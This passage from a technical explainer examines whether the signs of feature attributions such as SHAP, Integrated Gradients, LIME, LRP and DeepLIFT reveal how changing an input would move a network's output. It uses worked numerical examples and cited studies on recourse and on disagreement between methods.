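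| Attribution | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Slope at the input | +1 | −1 |

A rule whose only input is $-0.6$ cannot distinguish A from B, so it answers "raises" with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is therefore correct for A with probability $p$ and for B with probability $1 - p$. Its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which gives the bound in the theorem.

We can't infer the direction from a larger attribution either. If both lines start from $-50$ at the baseline instead of 0.6, both models get an attribution of $+50$ but still move in opposite directions near the input. The same problem arises with more features. We can build a pair of bent functions for each feature and add up one from each pair, and by linearity each feature keeps its own attribution. The full set of attributions is then consistent with either direction for every feature.

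The theorem doesn't apply to the slope, which isn't complete, and the slope directly distinguishes A from B. LIME isn't complete either. It fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs at randomly altered versions of the input, and whether it can distinguish A from B depends on how far those altered inputs lie from the original. If they stay between 0.9 and 1.1, the fitted line has a slope of $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, but if most of them lie below 0.9, both fitted lines slope downwards.

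### How often the sign is wrong

We can't infer from a worst-case theorem how common such models are. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this in Proposition 3.10, which states that the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models drawn at random from a simple family.

This result requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, a condition the paper doesn't state. The proof in the appendix leaves out a term that contains the baseline's mean, and leaving it out is valid only when that mean is zero.

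We can see how much this matters by extending the opening example to $f(x) = x^2 - cx$, again at $x = 1$, with $c$ drawn evenly from $-2$ to 2. The slope is $2 - c$, which is never negative. If the baseline has mean $m$ and mean square $s$, the attribution is

$$\phi = (1 - s) - c\,(1 - m)$$

If the baseline has a mean of zero, the attribution is negative whenever $c$ is larger than $1 - s$. For a baseline fixed at 0, that means $c$ above 1, which occurs in 25% of the draws. For a baseline that is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, it means $c$ above 0, which occurs in 50%. The baseline in the opening example has a mean square of 0.6, so the attribution is negative in 40% of the draws.

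If the baseline is fixed at 0.8 instead, then $m = 0.8$ and $s = 0.64$, and the attribution is negative only when $c$ is above 1.8, which happens in 5% of the draws. The error rate falls because the baseline is close to the input, so the model's output has little room to change direction between them.

Analysts often meet the condition in practice by standardising each column and using the training data as the background dataset, which gives every feature a baseline mean of zero. But the figure of 25% to 50% describes formulas with random coefficients, and the proposition doesn't establish how often the sign misleads in networks trained to fit data.

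### Which way to change an input

The most practical use of the forecasting interpretation is recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would lead to a better outcome. For example, a person whose loan application a model has rejected may want to know whether to ask for a longer or a shorter repayment period. Bilodeau and colleagues show in Corollary 3.9 that, under the same assumptions as before, advice based on a complete and linear method can be no better than a guess. Such advice would include telling the applicant to ask for a shorter period because the period's attribution is negative.

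The question itself can be ambiguous, because the answer can depend on the size of the change. In the opening example, someone at $x = 1$ who wants a higher output can increase $x$ slightly. A small decrease would lower the output, but decreasing $x$ to $-0.1$ would raise it to 0.11. A single sign can't express this, so an analyst has to decide how large a change is realistic before asking which direction raises the output.

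Good advice must also change abruptly in some places. For $f(x) = x^2$, a person at $x = 0.01$ can raise the output by slightly increasing $x$, while a person at $x = -0.01$ can raise it by slightly decreasing $x$. A method that gives both people the right direction must change the sign of its attribution between them. If its attributions vary smoothly, they must pass through zero somewhere in between, where they give no direction. Useful advice here conflicts with users' frequent wish for similar inputs to receive similar explanations.

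An attribution can also be positive for a feature that makes no difference at all when changed alone. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct a model with two features that can each be 0 or 1. With one choice of its constant, the outputs are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
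| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input $(1, 1)$, changing $x_2$ has no effect, because the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. Changing $x_1$ moves the output from 1 to 1.5. The average output over the four rows is 0.75, so the SHAP values must add up to 0.25. If $x_1$ is known first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, and learning $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ is known first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and learning $x_1$ then lowers it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives

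$$\phi_1 = \frac{0.25 + (-0.25)}{2} = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{0 + 0.5}{2} = +0.25$$

The feature that matters for this input gets zero, and $x_2$ gets the whole difference. An applicant who followed the SHAP values would try to change $x_2$, which would have no effect.

Létoffé and colleagues call these scores unsatisfactory and prove that the same pattern occurs in models that are smooth or whose output can change only at a limited rate, so the problem isn't confined to artificial models with sudden jumps. Their results show that such models exist, but not how common they are. The SHAP values are correct averages over the two orders, and are misleading only when someone uses them to decide which feature to change.

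Someone seeking recourse may also want to know which feature matters most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines such rankings when features are strongly correlated. Several models can then predict equally well while relying on different features, so the order of two features can reverse from one model to the next. In simulations where two features had equal effects, their order reversed about half the time, regardless of how strong the correlation was. When the effects differed by 0.10, the rate was still 48% for one version of SHAP and 34% for another, run with an approximation in the SHAP software. These figures describe the order of the features, not their signs, but they suggest that advice about which feature to change may no longer hold after the model is retrained.

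### Evidence from trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each and examining 20 test examples. One task was to predict from the attributions whether a feature should increase or decrease. The researchers determined the correct answer by changing the feature's value and recording whether the network's output rose or fell. This is a fair test of the forecasting interpretation because it doesn't depend on what a person finds plausible.

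They present the results as ROC curves. The rule labels a case as rising when the attribution is above a threshold. As the threshold varies, the curve plots the share of rising cases that the rule labels correctly against the share of falling cases that it wrongly labels as rising. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and a better method gives a curve above it.

The plain gradient and LIME did better than SHAP and IG in some of these plots. This fits the theory, since neither the gradient nor LIME is complete and both can use information from close to the input. The paper reports the results only as curves, so readers can't get an error rate for each method from it. Twenty test examples are also too few to show how the methods compare on unusual inputs.

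Slopes scored badly in Iselborn and colleagues' replacement test because that test required a comparison with the baseline. Here, SHAP and IG are being tested on the effect of small changes, which slopes measure by definition. The ranking of attribution methods therefore depends on what the test measures.

In another experiment, reported in *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, Tjoa, Khok and colleagues (2022) added each heatmap to the image it explained, which brightened pixels with positive values and darkened those with negative values. If a positive value meant that increasing the pixel would favour the class, the networks should have become more confident in the classes they had predicted.

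With gradient times input, accuracy fell in all eight combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ResNet34's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 52.6%. It fell less, to 61.0%, with DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a baseline.

A linear model shows one way this can happen. If a feature has weight $w$ and value $x$, gradient times input gives it an attribution of $wx$. Adding this amount to the feature changes the output by $w \cdot wx = w^2 x$, which is negative whenever $x$ is negative, whatever the sign of $w$. Tjoa and colleagues standardised the ImageNet images, which makes dark pixels negative, so this may account for part of the fall. The size of the change is another likely cause. They scaled each heatmap so that its largest absolute value was 1, and a step that large can lower the output even when a smaller step in the same direction would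 raise it.

Tjoa and colleagues also made their own heatmaps by searching for values that raise the score of the correct class when added to the image. In these heatmaps, a negative value means that lowering the pixel favours the class. The researchers warn against concluding that a negative value contributes negatively to the prediction, and illustrate this with a model with two inputs and two classes.

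In one setting of the model, each class's score increases as its own input becomes more negative. Suppose the inputs for the first and second classes are $-0.95$ and $-0.05$, so their scores before the final function are 0.95 and 0.05. The heatmap formula gives values of about $-2.03$ and $-0.05$. Adding these to the inputs raises the first score to 2.98 and the second only to 0.10. Adding the strongly negative heatmap value made the first class more likely because it moved a negative input further from zero.

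This caution applies to heatmaps that show a direction of change, such as the plain gradient. In the example, the slope of the first class's score with respect to the first input is $-1$, but the input's value of $-0.95$ raises that score compared with an input of zero. A reader who saw only blue on the heatmap would probably conclude that this input lowered the class's score.

### When the sign does reveal the direction

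The theorem concerns a guarantee that would have to hold for every model in a rich class, so one pair of models like A and B is enough to break it. It doesn't show that an attribution from a particular trained network is misleading. If training rarely produces networks that turn sharply near an input, the sign could still be right most of the time. But the attributions are the same whether or not the network turns, so the analyst would need other evidence that such networks are rare.

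For some classes of models, the sign of an attribution can show whether increasing the input would raise the output. In a linear model, an analyst can work out the sign of the slope from the sign of the attribution, but only if they know whether the input is above or below the baseline (or the feature's mean, with a background dataset). If the input equals the baseline, the attribution is zero whatever the slope is.

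A model is monotone in a feature if raising the feature never lowers the output, or never raises it, whatever the values of the other features. If the analyst knows that the model is monotone in a feature but not in which direction, a nonzero attribution from IG or Shapley values, computed against a single baseline, shows the direction. If the feature is above its baseline value and its attribution is positive, raising the feature never lowers the output. A small increase still might not raise the output, because the function may be flat near the input.

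With a background dataset, the rule for linear models can give the wrong direction even when the output is monotonic in the input. Suppose that the output rises throughout, from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.1 at $x = 3$ and 10 at $x = 5$. If half of the dataset is at 0 and half at 5, the attribution at $x = 3$ is $0.1 - 5 = -4.9$. The input is above the dataset's mean of 2.5, so under the linear rule, the negative attribution would imply that the output falls as $x$ rises. The analyst can avoid this error by using only baseline values on one side of the input.

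For smooth models, there is also a limit on how wrong the forecast can be. Take a one-feature model whose slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$, and let $d$ be the distance $x - x'$ from the baseline to the input. Then

$$\bigl|\phi - d\,f'(x)\bigr| \le \frac{M d^2}{2}$$

The sign of $\phi/d$ must match the sign of the slope if the slope's size is greater than $M|d|/2$. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, the slope is 1 and $M$ is 2. With a baseline of 0.8, $M|d|/2$ is 0.2, so the signs must match, and the attribution is $+0.16$. With a baseline of $-0.775$, $M|d|/2$ is 1.775, which is larger than the slope, so the signs can differ, and the attribution is in fact negative.

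Few analysts know $M$ for a real network, but IG offers a simpler check. The software already calculates slopes between the baseline and the input, then averages them. If all the slopes, including the one at the input, have the same sign, the average has that sign too and correctly predicts the direction of a small change's effect. If the signs are mixed, the attribution can be an average of opposite effects. Most software reports only the final average, so the analyst has to request the individual slopes.

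### Asking the model directly

An analyst who can run the network can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They prove a guarantee for this approach and conclude that it can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

For a single proposed change, the method is very simple. If $\delta$ is the size of the change and the other features stay the same, the analyst computes

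$$f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_n) - f(x)$$

This needs two runs of the network. IG needs many more calculations and, as models A and B show, may still not tell us whether increasing the input would raise the output. For very small changes, the plain slope is enough, and one backward pass computes it for all features.

Predicting the effect of a large change requires querying the model at the new input, because the slope can give the wrong direction. For $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 0.4$, the slope is $-0.2$, which correctly predicts that the output falls if $x$ increases slightly. But increasing $x$ to 1.1 raises the output from $-0.24$ to 0.11. An applicant who could realistically make the larger change would therefore get the wrong advice from the slope.

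To check whether the output would rise across a range of increases, such as every increase up to 10%, the analyst can test values chosen at random from the range. If the output fails to rise for at least 5% of the range, the probability that 59 random tests all miss those values is at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.9%. No number of tests can rule out a very narrow dip unless the analyst knows how quickly the output can change.

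Questions about changing several features at once are harder to answer, because 20 features that can each go up or down by a set amount give $2^{20}$ combinations, more than a million. Attributions may help the analyst choose which features to try first, provided that the analyst tests each choice on the model.

A query also does not show what would happen if a person changed the feature in real life. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from the causal effect of changing a feature, and regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation where decisions have serious consequences. If the analyst raises the income on a loan application and changes nothing else, the query shows how the model would score that altered form. But an applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may also change their working hours and length of employment, which the model may use too. To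 predict the applicant's new score, the analyst has to know which other features would change and include those changes in the query.

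## Why do methods give the same input different signs?

Two methods can explain the same output with the same baseline and still give a feature opposite signs. This often happens when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose that a network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not good" and of its parts as follows:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
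| Neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −2 |

Occlusion removes "good" from the full phrase and leaves "not", which changes the score from $-2$ to $-0.5$. The attribution of "good" is therefore $-2 - (-0.5) = -1.5$.

The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the words. If "good" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to 2, and if it comes second, it moves the score from $-0.5$ to $-2$:

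$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \frac{(2 - 0) + (-2 + 0.5)}{2} = +0.25$$

The occlusion figure measures the effect of "good" when "not" is already present, which is to make the phrase more negative. The Shapley value averages that effect with the effect of adding "good" when "not" is absent, weighting the two equally. Both methods give "not" a negative sign, with $-4$ from occlusion and $-2.25$ from the Shapley value. The Shapley values sum to $-2$, as completeness requires, while the occlusion figures sum to $-5.5$.

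We can measure the interaction by subtracting the separate effects of the two words from their joint effect:

$$-2 - 2 - (-0.5) = -3.5$$

On its own, "good" adds 2. Occlusion adds the whole interaction to that, which gives $2 - 3.5 = -1.5$. The Shapley value adds half of it, which gives $2 - 1.75 = +0.25$. Any method that assigns "good" less than four sevenths of the interaction gives it a positive attribution. Nothing in the network determines the right share, so splitting the interaction equally is a convention, though a natural one.

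The positive sign is also fragile because it depends on how the network scores "not" alone, a one-word text that may never have appeared in the training data. The scores of $+2$ and $-2$ cancel in the Shapley formula, so the value for "good" is minus half the score of "not" alone. If the network scored "not" alone at $+0.5$, "good" would get $-0.25$.

Gradient-based methods also need a score for partly present words. The simplest formula that fits the table is $2g - 0.5n - 3.5gn$, where $g$ and $n$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Along the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the slope for $g$ falls steadily from 2 to $-1.5$. IG averages this slope and gives $+0.25$, the same as the Shapley value. Gradient times input uses only the slope at $(1, 1)$ and gives $-1.5$, the same as occlusion.

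### Influences that cancel

Interaction can also produce attributions of zero for features that matter. Take $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The slopes are $2(x_1 - x_2)$ and $-2(x_1 - x_2)$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on the straight line from the baseline, so both slopes are zero there and IG gives both inputs zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because each input raises the output by 1 if it is changed from 0 to 1 first and lowers it by 1 if it is changed second. Occlusion gives each input $-1$, because setting either one to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

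Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem here, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path and two zero attributions satisfy it. A small change in the input then determines the signs that IG gives. At $(1, 0.9)$, IG gives $+0.1$ to $x_1$ and $-0.09$ to $x_2$, and at $(0.9, 1)$ the signs are reversed. Occlusion gives both inputs negative values at both points.

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, study this kind of cancellation inside networks. Their example is a single unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

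$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$$

Here $x_1 = 1$ means that the patient has chest pain, and $x_2 = 1$ means that the pain worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. With both present, the sum is $-0.1$ and the output is 0. Since the sum is negative along the whole path from $(0, 0)$, IG gives both symptoms zero, as do gradient times input and LRP. Removing the second symptom would raise the output to 0.9, so occlusion gives $x_2$ an attribution of $-0.9$. It gives $x_1$ zero, because the second symptom keeps the output at 0 with or without the chest pain. The Shapley values are $+0.45$ for $x_1$ and $-0.45$ for $x_2$.

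Dejl and colleagues say that two sets of features conflict if either at least partly reverses the change that the other makes to the output. They estimate that gradient-based methods miss conflicts involving 49% of the units in ordinary multilayer networks and 30% of those in transformers for tabular data. To get these figures, they counted inactive units with nonzero inputs. This includes units whose inputs all push downwards, which aren't in conflict, but leaves out conflicts in active units. The percentages therefore show that cancellation is common, but not exactly how common. They also concern internal units, so they don't mean that half of the input features have misleading signs.

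Attributions can also jump when a unit is close to switching on. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, moving $x_2$ from $-1.01$ to $-0.99$ raises the output by only 0.01. Under both gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline, the attribution for $x_1$ goes from 0 to $+1$ and the attribution for $x_2$ goes from 0 to $-0.99$.

### Methods that drop negative contributions

Some methods change or delete signs on purpose. Saliency maps, for example, show the absolute values of gradients. Guided Backpropagation works backward through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation, but sets any negative signal to zero at each ReLU. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* warns that it can therefore fail to highlight inputs that lower the output.

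That paper also shows that the deletion can leave irrelevant inputs with positive attributions. It describes a network trained on simulated DNA sequences, into which patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to had been inserted. For the task of detecting GATA1, Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input gave positive attributions to TAL1 patterns, which have no bearing on that task.

Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that the modified VGG19 misled, drops negative values at the end. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, gives each a weight $w_k$ equal to the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, and adds them up:

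$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The ReLU turns every negative total into zero. Suppose two maps have weights of 1 and $-2$. A location where both maps have the value 1 gets a total of $-1$, and a location where both are 0 gets a total of 0. Both locations appear as zero on the heatmap, although the first counts against the class and the second has no effect. To tell them apart, an analyst has to look at the total before the ReLU.

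LRP keeps or drops negative contributions depending on the rule that the analyst chooses. Let $a_i$ be the output of unit $i$ in one layer and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next, so that it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the total $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. If $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, the $\varepsilon$ rule gives unit $i$

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

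where $\varepsilon$ is the small number that keeps the division stable. The $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule counts only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj}, 0)}\,R_j$$

This is one case of a family in which $\alpha$ weights the positive contributions, $\beta$ weights the negative ones and $\alpha - \beta = 1$. If two inputs contribute 6 and $-4$ to an output of 2, the rules divide the relevance of 2 like this:

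| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ (with $\varepsilon$ close to 0) | +6 | −4 |
| $\alpha_2\beta_1$ | +4 | −2 |
| $\alpha_1\beta_0$ | +2 | 0 |

All three pairs add up to 2. Koenen and Wright note that in a network with only ReLU units, the $\varepsilon$ rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the same attributions as gradient times input. The first and last rows therefore differ only because their methods treat negative contributions differently.

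With $\alpha_1\beta_0$, every fraction is zero or positive, so every attribution is zero or has the same sign as the explained output. For example, if the two inputs contribute 4 and $-6$, the logit is $-2$. The rule attributes all of the $-2$ to the first input, which raised the logit, and zero to the second, which lowered it. A blue heatmap from this rule may therefore show only that the logit was negative.

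### Why positive-only propagation loses the class

Dropping negative contributions causes a bigger problem in deep networks. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, used $\alpha_1\beta_0$ to explain the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" logits of the image network VGG-16 for the same picture. They scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and found a total absolute difference of 0.000371, so the maps were practically identical. A region that is equally positive for the cat and the dog can't be evidence for the cat in particular.

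The reason lies in how the fractions multiply. The rule's fractions for one layer form a matrix without negative entries, and working back through several layers multiplies these matrices together. Multiplying by such a matrix mixes its columns in positive proportions, so the results always lie between the columns. With each further layer they lie closer together, until every starting point leads to nearly the same direction. In the limit, the product has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$, which mathematicians call a rank-1 matrix. For any starting vector $v$,

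$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

The expression in brackets is a single number. The choice of class affects the map only through $v$, so it can change the map's scale and flip its overall sign, but it can't change which pixels stand out.

A network with two units in every layer shows how fast this happens. Suppose each unit passes 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.4 to the other unit in the layer below. For comparison, a signed rule passes on 1.5 and $-0.5$, which also add up to 1. We start with a relevance of 1 on either the first or the second class.

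| Layers | Positive only, class 1 | Positive only, class 2 | Signed, class 1 | Signed, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 4.5, −3.5 | −3.5, 4.5 |

After three layers, the positive-only attributions for the two classes differ by less than 0.01, while the signed ones have moved further apart. The growth of the signed values is also a drawback. Sixt and colleagues found that versions of LRP with a large enough $\alpha$ and $\beta$ avoid the convergence but give noisy heatmaps.

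Their theorem assumes some conditions and an infinite sequence of layers, so they also measured the effect in trained networks. They used 200 images with a small six-layer network and two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started from two random relevance vectors rather than a class, and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors as they moved back through the network. A similarity of 1 means that both point in the same direction. Every method they tested that replaces the gradient with its own backward rule reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input. Even the small network had a median above 0.999999 with $\alpha_1\beta_0$. The common setting $\alpha_2\beta_1$ also converged, so keeping some negative relevance doesn't always prevent this.

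DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance mix from layer to layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others. Using the signed rule for the final dense layers and the $\alpha\beta$ rule for the rest helped only in part. On VGG-16, changing the class could then change how bright a broad area was, but not which details within it stood out.

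These results also explain why such maps can look convincing. Most benchmark images contain a single object, so a map that highlights the object appears correct whichever class is being explained. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these maps represent the input information the network uses, not a score for each input. If that is right, the maps can still be useful, but their signs don't show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

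An experiment by Cai and colleagues provides further evidence that negative attributions carry information about the task. They removed 90% of the pixels from images and retrained the network on the rest. When they removed the pixels with the highest signed attributions first, negatively attributed pixels on the object remained and revealed the class. When they ranked pixels by absolute value, which also removed strongly negative pixels, accuracy fell to 6% below the level for random removal.

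### Tracking positive and negative influences separately

DeepLIFT has two rules for passing contributions through a unit such as a ReLU. The simpler one, Rescale, multiplies every incoming contribution by the same factor, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It gives zero to both symptoms in the heart attack example, because the output doesn't change.

The second rule, RevealCancel, first adds up the positive contributions to the unit's input and the negative ones separately. Call these sums $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$, and let $x^0$ be the unit's input at the baseline. The rule then averages the effect of the positive sum over two cases, with and without the negative sum:

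$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta^- + \Delta^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta^-)\bigr]$$

The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the plus and minus signs on the sums. These are Shapley values with two players, the positive inputs as a group and the negative inputs as a group. In the heart attack example, $\Delta^+ = 0.9$ and $\Delta^- = -1$, so

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0.45, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.9) = -0.45$$

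Chest pain gets $+0.45$ and the other symptom gets $-0.45$.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* illustrates the rule with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Let $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a zero baseline. The ReLU's input and output are both 2. Rescale attributes $+3$ of this output to $x_1$ and $-1$ to $x_2$. After the network subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, the attributions are $3 - 3 = 0$ for $x_1$ and $+1$ for $x_2$. IG gives the same attributions. With RevealCancel, the positive sum of 3 contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 2.5$ to the ReLU's output and the negative sum of $-1$ contributes $-0.5$. After the subtraction, both inputs get $+0.5$, which better reflects that a minimum depends on both.

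The difference also showed up in the DNA experiment, where one task was to detect sequences that contain both patterns. Gradient times input, IG and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total attribution of zero or less, although the network needed it for a positive answer. RevealCancel never did. But RevealCancel isn't always better, because it can give credit to a weak positive input even when the unit receiving it never switched on. The researchers got less noise when they used it only in the last, fully connected layer.

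RevealCancel still ends with one number for each input, and that number can be zero if the input has opposite effects through two parts of the network. Dejl and colleagues use the XNOR function as an example, which is 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One network that computes it is

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, RevealCancel gives $x_1$ a contribution of $+0.5$ to the first ReLU and $-0.5$ to the second. The network subtracts both ReLU outputs, so $x_1$ gets $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. $x_2$ also gets $0$.

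The method Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE) gives each input two scores, one for positive influence and one for negative, and carries them separately through the network. At a linear layer, a negative weight turns positive influence into negative influence and vice versa. At a ReLU or similar unit, a constant $c$ sets how much the scores include effects that other inputs have cancelled, from none at $c = 0$ to all at $c = 1$.

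In the XNOR network with $c = 1$, $x_1$ has a positive influence of 1 at the first ReLU, which would have switched the unit on if $x_2$ had not cancelled it. CAFE keeps this influence, and the subtraction turns it into a negative score of 1. At the second ReLU, $x_1$ has a negative influence of 1, which cancels the influence of $x_2$. The subtraction turns this into a positive score of 1, so $x_1$ ends with both $+1$ and $-1$. We can check both scores by changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 when $x_2$ is 0 and raises it from 0 to 1 when $x_2$ is 1. CAFE also gives the constant 1 in the formula a positive score of 1, which shows that the network outputs 1 here without any net contribution from the inputs.

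Dejl and colleagues ran a more realistic test on seven tabular datasets. They measured infidelity, an error score for how well attributions predict the change in output when the input changes. For ordinary networks, CAFE with $c = 0.5$ matched or beat every other method of similar speed. The gain was clear on home loan records, with an error of 11.89 against 13.81 for IG, but tiny on census income data, at 27.549 against 27.578. CAFE can also give a positive score to an input that has no influence. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x))$ is zero for every $x$, yet at $x = 1$ with $c = 1$ CAFE gives $x$ a score of 1. This happens because CAFE examines each unit separately, so it counts the cancelled effect in the first unit even though that effect could never reach the output.

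### One unit, several signs

Dejl and colleagues also describe a unit for which common methods disagree completely. It uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The input is $(2, 2)$ and the baseline $(1, 1)$. Weights of 50 and $-51$ reproduce their published scores:

$$y = \mathrm{GELU}(50x_1 - 51x_2)$$

The weighted sum falls from $-1$ at the baseline to $-2$ at the input, while the output rises from $-0.16$ to $-0.05$. The last two rows of the table follow from the formula in the same way.

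| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −8.52 | +8.69 |
| IG | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| LRP | +2.28 | −2.32 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| Shapley values | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| Occlusion | −0.05 | −49.05 |

Between $-2$ and $-1$, GELU falls as the sum rises. Raising $x_1$ increases the sum, so the methods in the first three rows, which use the unit's behaviour at the input or between it and the baseline, give $x_1$ a negative attribution. The Shapley value also includes the case where $x_1$ moves to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 1. The sum and the output are then both 49, and this case outweighs the rest, making the attribution positive. RevealCancel gives the same values because each of its two groups contains one input. Occlusion gives both inputs negative values because resetting either one to 1 would raise the output,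 by 0.05 for $x_1$ and by 49.05 for $x_2$.

LRP instead multiplies the output, $-0.05$, by the input's fraction of the sum. $x_1$ contributes 100 to a sum of $-2$, a fraction of $-50$, so its attribution is $+2.28$. It is positive because both factors are negative, and its sign matches that of the Shapley value only by coincidence.

The weights are extreme, and the attributions of 5 or more are far larger than the change in output of 0.11. Large attributions of opposite sign that almost cancel are a warning that the signs may depend on the method.

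### How often signs disagree in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced measures of how far two explanations of one prediction differ, including one for signs. Sign agreement takes the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions under each method. It counts the features that are on both lists with the same sign, and divides by $k$:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{\text{features on both lists with the same sign}}{k}$$

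For "not good" with $k = 2$, occlusion and the Shapley value both list the two words but agree only on the sign of "not", so the sign agreement is 1/2. With $k = 1$, both methods list only "not", and the sign agreement is 1. Sign agreement can depend heavily on $k$ because small attributions change sign more easily.

Sign agreement can also be low either because the methods chose different features or because they chose the same features and gave them different signs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall. If the lists for one applicant overlapped to the same degree, sign agreement couldn't exceed 0.8, even if every shared feature had the same sign in both. With random signs, it would be about 0.4. Dividing the number of matching signs by the number of shared features,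 rather than by ten, would separate the two causes.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they met disagreeing explanations in their daily work. This figure covers every kind of disagreement, including the order of features, so it isn't a rate for reversed signs. Many comparisons measure only order. In the credit study, the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME on the eight shared features was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few features, even that correlation could be due to chance.

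Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different effects, and doesn't show that some explanations are worse. Their simulated data, which contain no interactions, make it possible to work out how often signs would differ for this reason alone. The outcome was

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, $X_3$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and 2, and $X_4$ is 0 or 1. If a network learned this formula exactly, the signs would differ as follows:

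| Comparison | Feature | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and IG with a zero baseline | $X_1$ | 50% of cases |
| Slope and IG with a zero baseline | $X_3$ | 33% |
| IG with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline | $X_2$ | 48% |
| IG with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline | $X_3$ | 33% |

Every sign reversal in the table comes from either the choice between slope and contribution or the choice of baseline. For example, $X_2$ lies between 0 and 2 in 48% of cases, which puts it above one baseline and below the other. When Koenen and Wright switched LRP to the rule that passes on only positive relevance, all the negative attributions in their trained network became zero.

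Their argument supports comparing signs only between methods that use the same baseline and explain the same output. Sarpong and Commey similarly trace many failures of attribution to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline or how they sample altered inputs. If methods still disagree when the baseline and output match, the disagreement points to interaction, curvature or approximation errors.

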